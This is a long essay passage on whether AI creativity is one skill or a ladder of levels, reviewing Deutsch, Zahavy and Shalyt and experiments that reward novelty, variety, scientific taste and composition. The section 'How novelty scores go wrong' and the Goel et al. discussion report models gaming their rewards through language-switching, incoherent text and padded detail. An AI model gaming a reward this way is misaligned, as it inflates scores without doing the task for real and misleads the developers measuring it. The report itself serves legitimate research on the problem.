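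Deutsch thinks that the capacity to create explanations sets people apart from every existing program. *Creative blocks* calls it "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and says that nobody can specify it the way programmers specify other software. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as generally as a person. Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, because a program either has this capacity or lacks it, and better performance on set tasks does not bring it closer.

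In Deutsch's view, reward is unlikely to produce such a capacity because it fixes what the system should aim at. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Deutsch believes in one ability, but his forecast for current models matches that of the ladder view. They could get better at creative puzzles indefinitely without coming any nearer to a theory of their own.

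If the capacity is all or nothing, one original explanation, even of something small, should be enough to show that a machine has it. That would be a good test if people could agree on what counts as an original explanation. But Deutsch also holds that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, so it is hard to say which result would change his mind.

The steps he lists also look like things a person or program can do more or less well. As in the earlier four-step calculation, gradual gains in these steps could make finished theories appear suddenly. A reader replying to *Creative blocks* similarly objected that creativity must use some form of search. In the discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, another reader expected a good procedure to go through vast numbers of explanations and discard most of them very early. Guessing would then be $T$ and criticism $E$,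 and both can improve gradually.

That second reader also saw a difficulty in having a program breed physics explanations, the way animal breeders select livestock, to explain dark matter. At every step, the program would need some indication of which candidates were closer to the truth, and it is unclear where that would come from for a theory that departs from everything known.

### Einstein's jump

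Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, centers his case against language models on this missing signal. He starts from three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. The discovery of Neptune and the work before it provide an example of each.

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | The result | From Newton's law and a planet's position, calculate how it disturbs Uranus |
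| Induction | Many cases and their results | A rule | From the orbits of many planets, find the law relating distance to period |
| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule, that explains it | From Newton's law and Uranus's odd path, propose an unseen planet |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack the mechanism for abduction.

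He takes his picture of discovery from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. Sense experience, $E$ (different from Wiggins's $E$), is at the bottom. A curved line rises from it to a set of axioms, $A$. This line represents a jump, $J$, that no logical procedure can produce. The scientist then deduces particular statements, $S$, from the axioms and compares them with experience.

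Deduction could not have produced the axioms of general relativity, because it starts from axioms. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and there was very little, so a machine that revised its theory to reduce its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Newton's theory implies that all bodies fall alike if inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals gravitational mass, on which gravity pulls. Newton's pendulum experiments confirmed that the two were equal to one part in a thousand, Laplace improved this to one part in ten million, and Eötvös reached one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan.

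Much of the later work, by contrast, was deduction. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, then dropped them because they mistakenly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. The mistake delayed the theory by more than two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such an error by checking which combinations of assumptions work. But someone would still have had to come up with the 1907 idea that started the work.

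That idea came from imagining a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity and would see anything he let go of float beside him. A physicist in an elevator accelerating through empty space would see all dropped objects fall at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon. He said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and Zahavy concludes that he relied on the remembered feeling of gravity. Zahavy argues that a language model is "structurally incapable" of the jump because it has only text.

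Zahavy also uses this history against the compression theory. A reward based on the observations of 1915 could penalize the right theory. In an invented example, Newton's law takes 500 bits to write down and Mercury's unexplained shift takes another 100 to record as an exception. A new theory that takes 700 bits and leaves no exceptions is longer in total, so the reward for finding it is −100. If later observations added 400 bits of exceptions to Newton's theory, the new one would save 300.

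Zahavy rejects one possible defense of compression, that Einstein was shortening the theories themselves by bringing inertia and gravity under one account. He says that simplicity is often visible only afterwards. Developing general relativity involved abandoned equations and unfamiliar geometry, which made matters more complicated before they became simpler. A machine designed to compress might instead have patched Newton's theory by adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan.

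This objection works against a learner that accepts only changes that pay off at once. But Schmidhuber's learner is supposed to maximise the rewards it expects over the rest of its life, up to time $T$:

$$u(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Such a learner could accept a more complicated theory for years if it expected large savings at the end. But around 1912, it would have had to predict that curved spacetime would justify the added complexity. The formula specifies what to maximise, but not how to make that prediction.

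### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Zahavy's argument about data explains why a machine driven only by prediction errors would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory. The argument does not establish the stronger claim that a language model's structure rules out the jump.

One difficulty is that abduction also happens lower on the ladder. Astronomers used it to propose both Neptune and Vulcan while keeping Newton's laws. A model incapable of abduction should therefore fail at much exploratory work too. Zahavy himself accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tests abductive leaps. Each puzzle gives two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Language models already solve many of these puzzles, so whatever ability they lack must be narrower than abduction.

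The border between abduction and induction is also less sharp than the argument requires, since both can produce a new rule. Zahavy counts ARC as abduction because two to five examples are too few for statistics, but he doesn't say how many examples would make it induction. If the two differ only in how many examples the solver needs, a model could move gradually from one to the other.

Zahavy answers that ARC lacks the physical side of Einstein's thinking. He calls this manipulative abduction, or thinking by doing, and recommends giving models a simulated world in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable. That may well help, but Einstein's having reached his idea through bodily imagination doesn't show that this was the only way to reach it. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the simulation would run over formal systems,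 so not every jump requires a bodily sense of gravity.

Einstein may not have needed bodily experience for his insight about gravity. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was already in print. From the statement that all bodies fall alike, a reasoner with only text can deduce that objects in a falling box float beside one another, and that someone inside could not tell the box from one drifting in empty space. Physicists had known the premise for centuries without making much of it. Einstein saw that the equality of the two masses called for a new theory of gravity, and it isn't obvious that this step depended on a remembered feeling of weight.

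Contradictions might supply the missing error signal, as prediction errors do in ordinary training. Zahavy grants that an AI could notice the contradiction between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, much as software flags buggy code. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that builds on contradictions of this kind. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that conclusions follow from fixed axioms. The proposed system would instead choose temporary axioms, deduce their consequences, and revise the axioms whenever it met a contradiction or a conflict with the data. This might not narrow the choice of axioms enough, since many sets of axioms are consistent and Zahavy is right that finding a contradiction is easier than deciding how to fix it.

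Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, also try to spell out the repair. They read Peirce's abduction as imposing constraints on the hypotheses worth considering, which a program can do. They use the historical record to reconstruct Einstein's path to the relativity of time as a series of formal rules, including one that swaps an assumption with a conclusion, and then have a computer assemble the path from those rules. Their model counts against the idea that the step is too mysterious to write down, but it doesn't show that a machine would have found the path in 1905, because they already knew where it led when they chose the rules.

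Zahavy's premises therefore support the weaker conclusion that training a model on text only to reduce prediction errors does little to encourage new axioms. This conclusion concerns training as much as structure, and it does not rule out that a different reward could encourage them.

He also suggests that machines may need strong beliefs about how the world ought to be. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, uses this idea to explain what drives discovery. Michael Faraday believed that an orderly Creator had made nature, so he expected its forces to share an underlying unity. Einstein could not accept separate sets of rules for gravity and electromagnetism. Convictions like these determine which rule changes a person tries first, so they act as search heuristics and are part of $T_L$ in Wiggins's notation.

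A developer could write such a preference into a model's instructions in one sentence. Telling a good conviction from a bad one would be much harder. Leslie's other example is Winston Churchill, whose stubbornness made him right about Hitler but also led to the disaster at Gallipoli.

### Which ideas are worth the effort

Shalyt and colleagues, physicists writing in July 2026, disagree with Zahavy about what machines lack, though they agree that Einstein did not build general relativity from data about Mercury. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories.

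| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors; photonic devices | Predicting protein folding and the weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws; the Lorentz force | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus; field theory | None |

Category C is the closest to Boden's transformation, and the empty cell looks like a missing rung, though AI systems have since produced mathematics that may change this. Shalyt and colleagues warn that the categories are not strict. For example, general relativity belongs in C, while the Schwarzschild metric, a particular solution of its equations, is technically closer to A, yet it revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood the theory.

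AI also reached the first two categories in a different order than a ladder would suggest. The program BACON was extracting laws from data in the 1970s, which is category B work. The best-known recent successes, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, fall in category A because they make very accurate predictions without stating any law. These are separate programs, so they reveal little about how training on one level affects a single model, but they do show that a machine can do some category B work without first mastering category A.

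Shalyt and colleagues don't think a lack of creativity explains the empty cell. They cite surprising AI results, such as AlphaGo's move 37 and the disproof of one of Paul Erdős's geometry conjectures, as signs that AI has no fundamental creative limit. They write that "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space." In their view, the scarce skill is estimating how much each new idea will yield for the effort. Top physicists have a gut feeling for how hard an idea is to carry out, whether it will become useful and whether anyone can test it.

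They argue that current training teaches models little of this judgement. People seldom write the gut feeling down, so models have little to learn it from. Training on human preferences also pulls answers towards a field's consensus. Einstein, by contrast, held on to relativity for a decade, and Johannes Georg Bednorz and Karl Alexander Müller worked against prevailing expectations for years before discovering a new class of superconductors.

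The paper's own examples suggest that creative work needs this judgement at every level, rather than that the judgement is a higher level itself. Shalyt and colleagues list four discoveries that came from "well-educated guesses", in which physicists assumed a symmetry or a simple form and then worked out what followed. They place Hans Bethe's solution for a chain of quantum spins and Robert Laughlin's theory of an unusual quantum fluid in category A, Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau's theory of superconductivity in B, and Giorgio Parisi's theory of disordered magnets in C.

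If judgement matters at every level, its absence would plausibly show mainly at the top because quick checks can take its place lower down. Suppose a model produces 1,000 new ideas, of which ten would work. If a program can check each idea in a second, the model can try all 1,000 and find the ten without judgement. But if each idea takes years to pursue and a laboratory can pursue only 20, picking them at random finds 0.2 working ideas on average. Generating twice as many ideas of the same quality doesn't raise that average, because the laboratory can still pursue only 20.

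A judge that keeps half of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones would pass about 15 of the original 1,000, and five of those would work. At the lower level, the same judge would make the results worse by discarding five good ideas that a quick check would have found. A model without judgement would therefore do well where checking takes little effort and badly where it takes a lot. Its scores would look like a ladder, even though the skill it lacks is not specific to changing rules.

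Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model two sets of problems. The first would be ordinary exploratory problems with only a few checks allowed. The second would require a change of rules, in a simulated world where the model can make thousands of checks. If the model lacks judgement, it should struggle with the first set and do much better on the second. If it still fails the second set, it is not producing the right ideas, and better judgement won't help.

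Judgement might be easier to train than Shalyt and colleagues suggest, at least for problems where ideas are easy to check. A developer could have a model rank its ideas before checking any of them, then check them all and reward the model for ranking them accurately. This needs no written record of anyone's intuition. The single-skill view would gain support if a model trained this way on puzzles and engineering problems also got better at picking out promising changes of rules. The improvement might not carry over, though. Estimating how long a calculation will take is useful in most fields, but a feel for which symmetry principles will prove fruitful may come only from working with many of them, and physics has had few to learn from.

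## Experiments that reward models for novelty

Several groups have trained language models with a reward for some part of creative work and then tested them on other tasks. How much a result supports the single-skill view depends on how different the test is from the training. The test can cover another subject, such as physics after training on computer science, or use another kind of task, such as story writing after training on a word game. It can also require a higher level of creative work, and only this kind of test would distinguish the single-skill view from the ladder view.

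Almost any kind of training can improve a model, so the most informative studies also train a comparison copy without the creative reward.

### From word associations to code and mathematics

Many psychologists think creative people are good at linking distant concepts. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, turned this idea into a reward. A second language model goes through each text with a checklist and scores its associations on four dimensions, which come from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's work on divergent thinking (producing many different ideas):

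- novelty: how unusual the connections are
- fluency: how many distinct connections there are
- flexibility: how many different categories they cover
- elaboration: how much detail the text gives about them

Training combined the four scores into one reward and ran for 100 rounds of 32 texts each. The models then wrote stories, computer programs and charts. Language models graded the stories and charts, while test suites checked the programs. The gains over each model's untrained version were:

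| Task | Deepseek-distill-7B | Phi-4-13B | Phi-3.5-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 12.1% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Code | 8.3% | 7.2% | −1.5% |
| Charts | 9.5% | 10.2% | 8.7% |

The paper also gives a second, slightly different set of figures for code and charts, with code gains of 7.9%, 6.3% and −1.2%.

The code result is the hardest to dismiss, because a test suite only checks whether a program works. But each model was compared only with itself before training, so other reinforcement learning might have improved the code just as much. The benefit is also unreliable, since Phi-3.5 got worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that rewarding associations can conflict with the precision that programming needs.

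The story scores leave more room for error. The reward favours elaboration, and a language model that grades stories may favour it too, so some of the gain could be extra detail. On a sample of stories, the training grader's scores matched people's fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78. That agreement may not last through longer training, because the model keeps learning what raises this grader's score.

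A game with a definite result avoids part of this problem. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game. The board shows a set of words, some of which are targets. A clue-giver who knows the targets must find one word that leads a partner to choose the targets and avoid the other words. For example, "platform" could link chair, altar and stage.

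The model practised both roles. When it gave a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash did the guessing, and when it guessed, the clue came from the training data. If $T$ is the set of targets, $N$ the other words on the board and $G$ the guesses, the reward is

$$r = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G \setminus (T \cup N)|}{|G|}$$

With four targets and four other words, the model's reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 if its partner guesses three targets and one other word. The last term penalises guesses that are not on the board.

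Nobody has to rate creativity in this game, but the reward doesn't measure novelty either. A clue earns full marks if it works, however obvious it is. On most training boards, all the targets came from one topic, so "ocean" would be a perfect clue for tide, wave and salt. The game probably trains a model to find recognisable links more than unusual ones.

Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on ten creativity benchmarks, which yield 23 scores, and four reasoning benchmarks. In one creativity test, the model lists ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The table shows how many different words each model gave in 100 answers, out of 1,000 words in all.

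| | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity scores that rose, out of 23 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Different words among 1,000 | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), out of 30 | 13 → 17 | 20 → 21 | 24 → 20 |
| AIME 2025, out of 30 | 8 → 10 | 17 → 19 | 22 → 22 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.4% → 47.0% | 52.5% → 54.5% | 61.1% → 59.1% |
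| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.1% → 89.2% | 94.3% → 94.2% | 95.1% → 95.0% |

They describe this as a trade-off that reverses with size: the smaller models gained precision in reasoning but lost creativity, while the 8B model gained creativity but lost some precision. Saying that the smaller models lost creativity is too strong, since more than half of their creativity scores rose, though they clearly lost variety.

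Their explanation starts from a known side effect of reinforcement learning with checkable answers: a model tends to concentrate on answers that score well. They speculate that association alone is enough to solve easy problems, so a small model can earn more reward by getting these right, whereas a larger model already solves them and searches for more varied answers to harder ones.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell by 31% in the 4B model's responses. It rose by 7% in the 1.7B model's responses, but they also became 2.45 times as long. Tokens become easier to predict as a text gets longer, so the extra length outweighed the rise. Only the 8B model combined slightly higher entropy with a modest increase in length. These measurements show how variety changed, but not why size should matter. The 8B model also started with 24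 of 30 problems right on AIME 2024, which left it less room to improve, and a drop of four problems could be partly chance.

The 8B model's creativity gains are consistent but small. Its score for long stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100, and its accuracy at finding a word that links three others rose from 34.3% to 35.1%. By the paper's count, the model improved on eight of the ten benchmarks. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5% of the time.

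One of the two failures was on New York Times Connections, a puzzle that closely resembles the training game. The player sorts 16 words into four groups. After training, the 8B model fully solved 47.2% of the puzzles, down from 50.8%. It reasoned for longer, which more often led it to put one word in two groups. With reasoning switched off, the trained and untrained models solved the same share.

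Deshpande and colleagues did not train a copy on another checkable task for comparison, so something other than the word game may have improved the smaller models' mathematics. They note that training on logic puzzles, board games and arcade games has also improved reasoning elsewhere. The study therefore shows that a gain carried over from a game to mathematics, but not that skill at association caused it.

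### Rewarding variety

A developer can also reward a model for giving answers that differ from one another. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two thirds of its quality score. The remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

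This study has a better comparison, because a second copy of the model was trained on the same 10,000 everyday chat prompts with a reward for quality alone. On a creative writing test, the original 8B Llama model had a rating of 636, computed from head-to-head contests. Training for quality alone raised it to 659, and training for both quality and variety, a method the paper calls DARLING, raised it to 905. So most of the gain came from rewarding variety. The training prompts were not specifically about creative writing, though everyday chat includes some.

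DARLING showed no clear benefit on a set of hard prompts from another benchmark, where the DARLING copy won 31.1% of its comparisons and the quality-only copy won 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. DARLING also improved competition mathematics, raising a 4B model's pass@128 (the share of problems with at least one right answer in 128 attempts) by 7.6 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the mathematics models were trained on mathematics, this result shows that the method works in two domains but not that training in one improves performance in the other.

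Albalak and colleagues later retested DARLING on Qwen3-8B. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and counted those that were good, distinct from one another and unlike the original model's answers. DARLING produced only 1.8 such answers on average, but its original reward did not favor answers unlike the original model's. Adding this criterion to the reward raised the count to 16.4. Their own method, in which a trained model writes guidance for an unchanged one, reached 22.8.

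More training data did not close the gap for a simpler direct method tested alongside. Raising the number of practice answers per prompt from 8 to 64 moved the trained model's answers further from the original model's, but average quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5.

Their guidance-writing model did work with other models. It trained only with Qwen3-8B, yet its guidance raised the number of distinct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, with slightly higher quality. The test prompts were open-ended and much like those in training, so this shows transfer to a new model more than to a new kind of problem. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can only draw out what the answering model can already do. If a model lacked an ability needed to change the rules of a field, this method could not supply it.

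Variety may be a property of the whole model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models on 15 tasks and found that a model with little variety on one task tends to have little on all of them. Reinforcement learning on code left a model with 88% of its original variety on average, whereas training it to follow instructions left 99%. These results are consistent with a single skill, but the shared factor could also be just how widely a model spreads its probability. Developers can change that spread with a sampling setting, which doesn't teach the model to recognise which unusual answers are good.

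### How novelty scores go wrong

Some measures of novelty are easy to exploit. When Li and colleagues replaced their comparison of meanings with a count of four-word sequences that responses did not share, models solving mathematics problems learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Both produced new word sequences, but the models' accuracy on single attempts fell slightly below that of models given ordinary training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text.

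Developers can block particular ways for a model to exploit its reward. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards variety in genre, tone, style and names. It also tests a penalty for unusual numbers of names, because a model could otherwise raise its score by changing how many it puts in a story. *TIGER* (2026) trains a model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone earns no reward.

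A novelty score can also fail to measure an idea's worth even when the model isn't gaming it. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) rewards a research idea for correct formatting and for differing from the papers retrieved by a search. A worthless idea can differ from every paper in the field, perhaps because researchers had good reason not to pursue it.

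### Learning to judge and propose research ideas

Shalyt and colleagues argued that AI lacks a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train this sense using citations. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period and rewarded a model, SciJudge, for picking the paper with more citations. In testing, an answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order of the two was reversed.

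A 30-billion-parameter SciJudge reached 82.7% accuracy, up from 69.7% before training and slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking. To test transfer between subjects, Tong and colleagues trained another copy on computer science alone. Its accuracy on physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. Training on computer science alone therefore produced about two fifths of the full gain in physics, and it produced about a third in mathematics. Some of what predicts citations seems to be common to many fields, but much has to be learned within each one.

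SciJudge also reached 88.5% accuracy at picking which of two conference papers had better review scores. It did much worse in an independent test in *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which turned papers into short proposals that describe the question, motivation, method and planned experiments but leave out the results. SciJudge picked the better-reviewed idea 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on citations, where its 60.6% was the highest score among 23 existing evaluators.

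One likely reason for the gap is that Tong and colleagues used titles and abstracts, and abstracts usually include results. A scientist choosing what to pursue doesn't have those results yet. The two tests also used different pairs, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

SciJudge agreed with two human experts only 20% of the time on 50 further pairs, each with one human idea and one from a language model. Training a model to score well with such a judge could make its ideas worse by the experts' standards. Xin and colleagues trained their own judge on a combination of reviews, citations and artificial comparisons, and it scored 67.8% on review pairs and 72.4% on citation pairs. They also found that evaluators that search the literature consistently rate published ideas as new.

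Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of SciJudge to train a second model, SciThinker, to propose follow-up ideas. SciThinker wrote several ideas for each of 4,000 recent papers, and each idea's reward was the share of the others it beat in SciJudge's comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, but three leading language models preferred the trained 30B model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when a judge without the citation training supplied the reward, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what SciJudge had learned from citations.

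Learning to propose one kind of research idea did not help SciThinker much on a closely related task. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a model summaries of two earlier papers and ask it to predict the main insight of a later paper that combined them. The reward is a language model's rating of how closely the prediction matches the real insight. They trained GIANTS-4B on this task, and it scored well above SciThinker, even when SciThinker was given both papers.

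Although GIANTS-4B was trained on about 10,000 examples from papers on language technology, it improved in all eight fields tested, including physics, economics and biology. It scored about a third higher than Gemini 3 Pro overall. He-Yueya and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing to reduce the risk that the model had just learned one judge's preferences. Two human raters also found its predictions closer to the real insights than the untrained model's in about 90% of comparisons, though they rated only 30 pairs.

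The test papers appeared after July 2023, but Qwen3 came out in 2025, and its pretraining data may have included some of them. This would be true of the model both with and without the reward training, so it does not by itself explain the gain. The reward might still have trained the model to recall those papers. It also favored reproducing a published idea, so the model's ideas were at most new to the model.

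Training in research planning also carries over between subjects. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, extracted research goals and lists of requirements from published papers and rewarded models for plans that met the requirements. A model trained on medical papers scored 15% higher on machine-learning goals than the same model without this training, as judged by three other models. It also did better on goals from a broad mix of scientific preprints than a model trained on such preprints. Goel and colleagues think it learned what makes a research plan good in general.

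For 70% of the goals, human experts preferred plans from a separate model trained on machine learning to plans from the untrained model. They found the trained model's plans sounder but less feasible. This training also carried a risk of gaming. After about 120 steps, scores from the training grader, a copy of the starting model, kept rising, but scores from a stronger grader no longer rose as fast. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, so the group used the model from step 100. The goals came from people, so the training rewarded sound planning more than novelty.

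Choosing the goals as well seems to be harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from language-model agents with papers published in 2026. The agents matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the level that human researchers reached. A proposal that nobody pursued could still be good, so this comparison measures agreement with a research community better than it measures creativity. According to the paper, the agents' main difficulty was turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

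### How far the gains reach

| Training | Most distant test that improved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Associations (Singh and colleagues) | Working code, for two of three models | Untrained version |
| Word game (Deshpande and colleagues) | Competition mathematics, for the two smaller models | Untrained version |
| Varied answers to chat prompts (Li and colleagues) | Creative writing | Same prompts, reward for quality only |
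| Citations in computer science (Tong and colleagues) | Citations in physics and mathematics | Untrained version |
| Insights in language technology (He-Yueya and colleagues) | Insights in seven other fields | Untrained version; imitation of real insights |
| Medical research plans (Goel and colleagues) | Machine-learning plans | Untrained version |

The evidence is strongest for transfer between subjects. Three groups found it using different rewards, and each kept the task the same while changing the subject. The evidence for transfer between kinds of task is weaker. The two studies of transfer from word associations to code or mathematics involve very different tasks, but neither separates the effect of the creative reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. Li and colleagues do separate these effects, but their tasks are much more alike.

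None of these studies tested transfer between levels. Linking words, writing stories and merging two papers are mostly combinational, and planning an experiment or writing a program usually stays within a field's existing rules. The results count against the idea that creative training helps only with the examples practised. They fit both the single-skill view and a ladder whose lower levels each cover many subjects.

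The data from He-Yueya and colleagues could support a first test across levels. Researchers could look among the 7,504 test papers for any that dropped an assumption shared by both earlier papers, and check whether GIANTS-4B improved as much on those as on the rest. There may be few of them, because the test papers were chosen for combining earlier work. But if GIANTS-4B improved only on the ordinary combinations, that would give the ladder view some of the evidence it now lacks.

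## Experiments on whether training adds new skills or combines old ones

Several experiments in mathematics and programming come closer to testing transfer between levels than the studies of creativity rewards do. They reward correct answers rather than novel ones, but the researchers control which skills a model practises and then test it on problems that need more than those skills alone.

### Harder cases, combined skills and changed methods

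Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, modelled a set of mathematics problems on Boden's three kinds of creativity. A program generates the problems from 40 templates and computes the answers, so the researchers know which method each problem needs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time and then gave it new ones of three kinds:

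- *Harder cases.* The model practises counting the rectangles in an eight-sided figure, then has to count them in a twelve-sided one.
- *Combined skills.* It practises finding the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- *Changed method.* The practised method fails on the test problem or becomes far too slow.

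One changed-method test starts from polynomials that a solver can crack by listing possible fractions and trying each as a root. The test equation is

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

The equation has no rational solution, but substituting $x = t - 2/t$ turns it into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$. One solution is $t^5 = 8$, which gives $x = 2^{3/5} - 2^{2/5}$, or about 0.196. Each step is school algebra once someone has thought of the substitution.

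The table gives the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| Test | Practised kind of problem | New kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases: logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder cases: geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Combined skills | Up to nearly +70 | About +6 in most pairings; 0 for common factors with roots |
| Changed method: matrix rank | +56 | −30, from a start of 70% |
| Changed method: most other settings | Gains | Accuracy stayed near zero |

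These results look like a ladder, since training brought large gains on some harder cases, small gains on combinations of skills and almost none on problems that require a different method. The one clear gain on that last group, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. Neither view predicts the fall on matrix rank, where practice at a lower level hurt performance at a higher one. Sun, Hu and colleagues think training can make a model rely on a familiar method at the expense of alternatives, though they saw such a fall in only one setting.

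The top level in this experiment demands less than Boden's top level. Mathematicians already know the substitution above, and using it breaks no rule of algebra. In Wiggins's notation, the solver changes $T$, the technique, but not $R$, the rules of the field. The model therefore failed at something easier than inventing a new theory. On greatest-common-factor problems, accuracy on the fifth level of difficulty also stayed at 3%, even after training on the first four.

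Several of the same researchers repeated the test with computer programs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. After training, the model solved 70–85% of basic problems, 50–75% of slightly harder ones and fewer than 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none, although its training had never combined them. It still solved almost none of the problems meant to require a changed method.

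So the result for combined skills depended on the subject. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that a program can handle two complications by merging two blocks of code, whereas combining two mathematical skills often takes a new plan. That seems right, and it means "combining" covers tasks of very different difficulty. The changed-method result is harder to interpret than the one in mathematics, because the test used starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever, and an accurate simulator should handle such a path like any other.

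### Teaching a model to compose

In the mathematics experiment, the model practised each skill separately, so it was never rewarded for combining them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewarding combinations makes a difference.

The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "planet" into "plnt" and then "tnlp". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first given the definitions and worked through examples. The researchers then trained it on its own correct answers with the definitions deleted, so it had to recall what each name meant. Next, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final string. One copy of the model trained on single functions, and another trained on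 pairs in which one function was applied to the output of the other. The tests used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

| Functions nested | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 25% | 64% |
| 3 | About 5% | 27–30% |
| 4 | About 1% | 15% |

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of those right but could hardly solve chains of three. Practising pairs improved performance on chains of three and four, which the model had never practised. The type of training also mattered, since a third copy that learned by imitating its own correct answers to the pair problems reached only 15% on pairs and never passed 2.6% on chains of three.

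The type of error also changed. On chains of three, the copy trained on single functions mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After practice on pairs, the model no longer ignored it, and its most common error was a mistake in one of the functions. The remaining weakness was therefore more in carrying out the steps than in working out how they fit together.

These problems leave out much of what makes combination creative, because the question states which functions to combine and in what order. A second test, the number game Countdown, came closer to invention because the player must find a way to reach a target using given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the game's basic skills solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised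 it to 35%, although none of this reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model that had practised combining string functions but lacked the game's basic skills failed completely.

Skill at composing therefore carried over to a different task, but only where the model already had the component skills. That transfer could support the single-skill view, while its dependence on existing skills could support the ladder view.

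### What later experiments found about composition

Practising combinations has also helped in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. After training on chains of two problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also helps with the separate skills, but that practising the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. OMEGA's result for combined skills fits this pattern, while the bouncing-ball programs are an exception.

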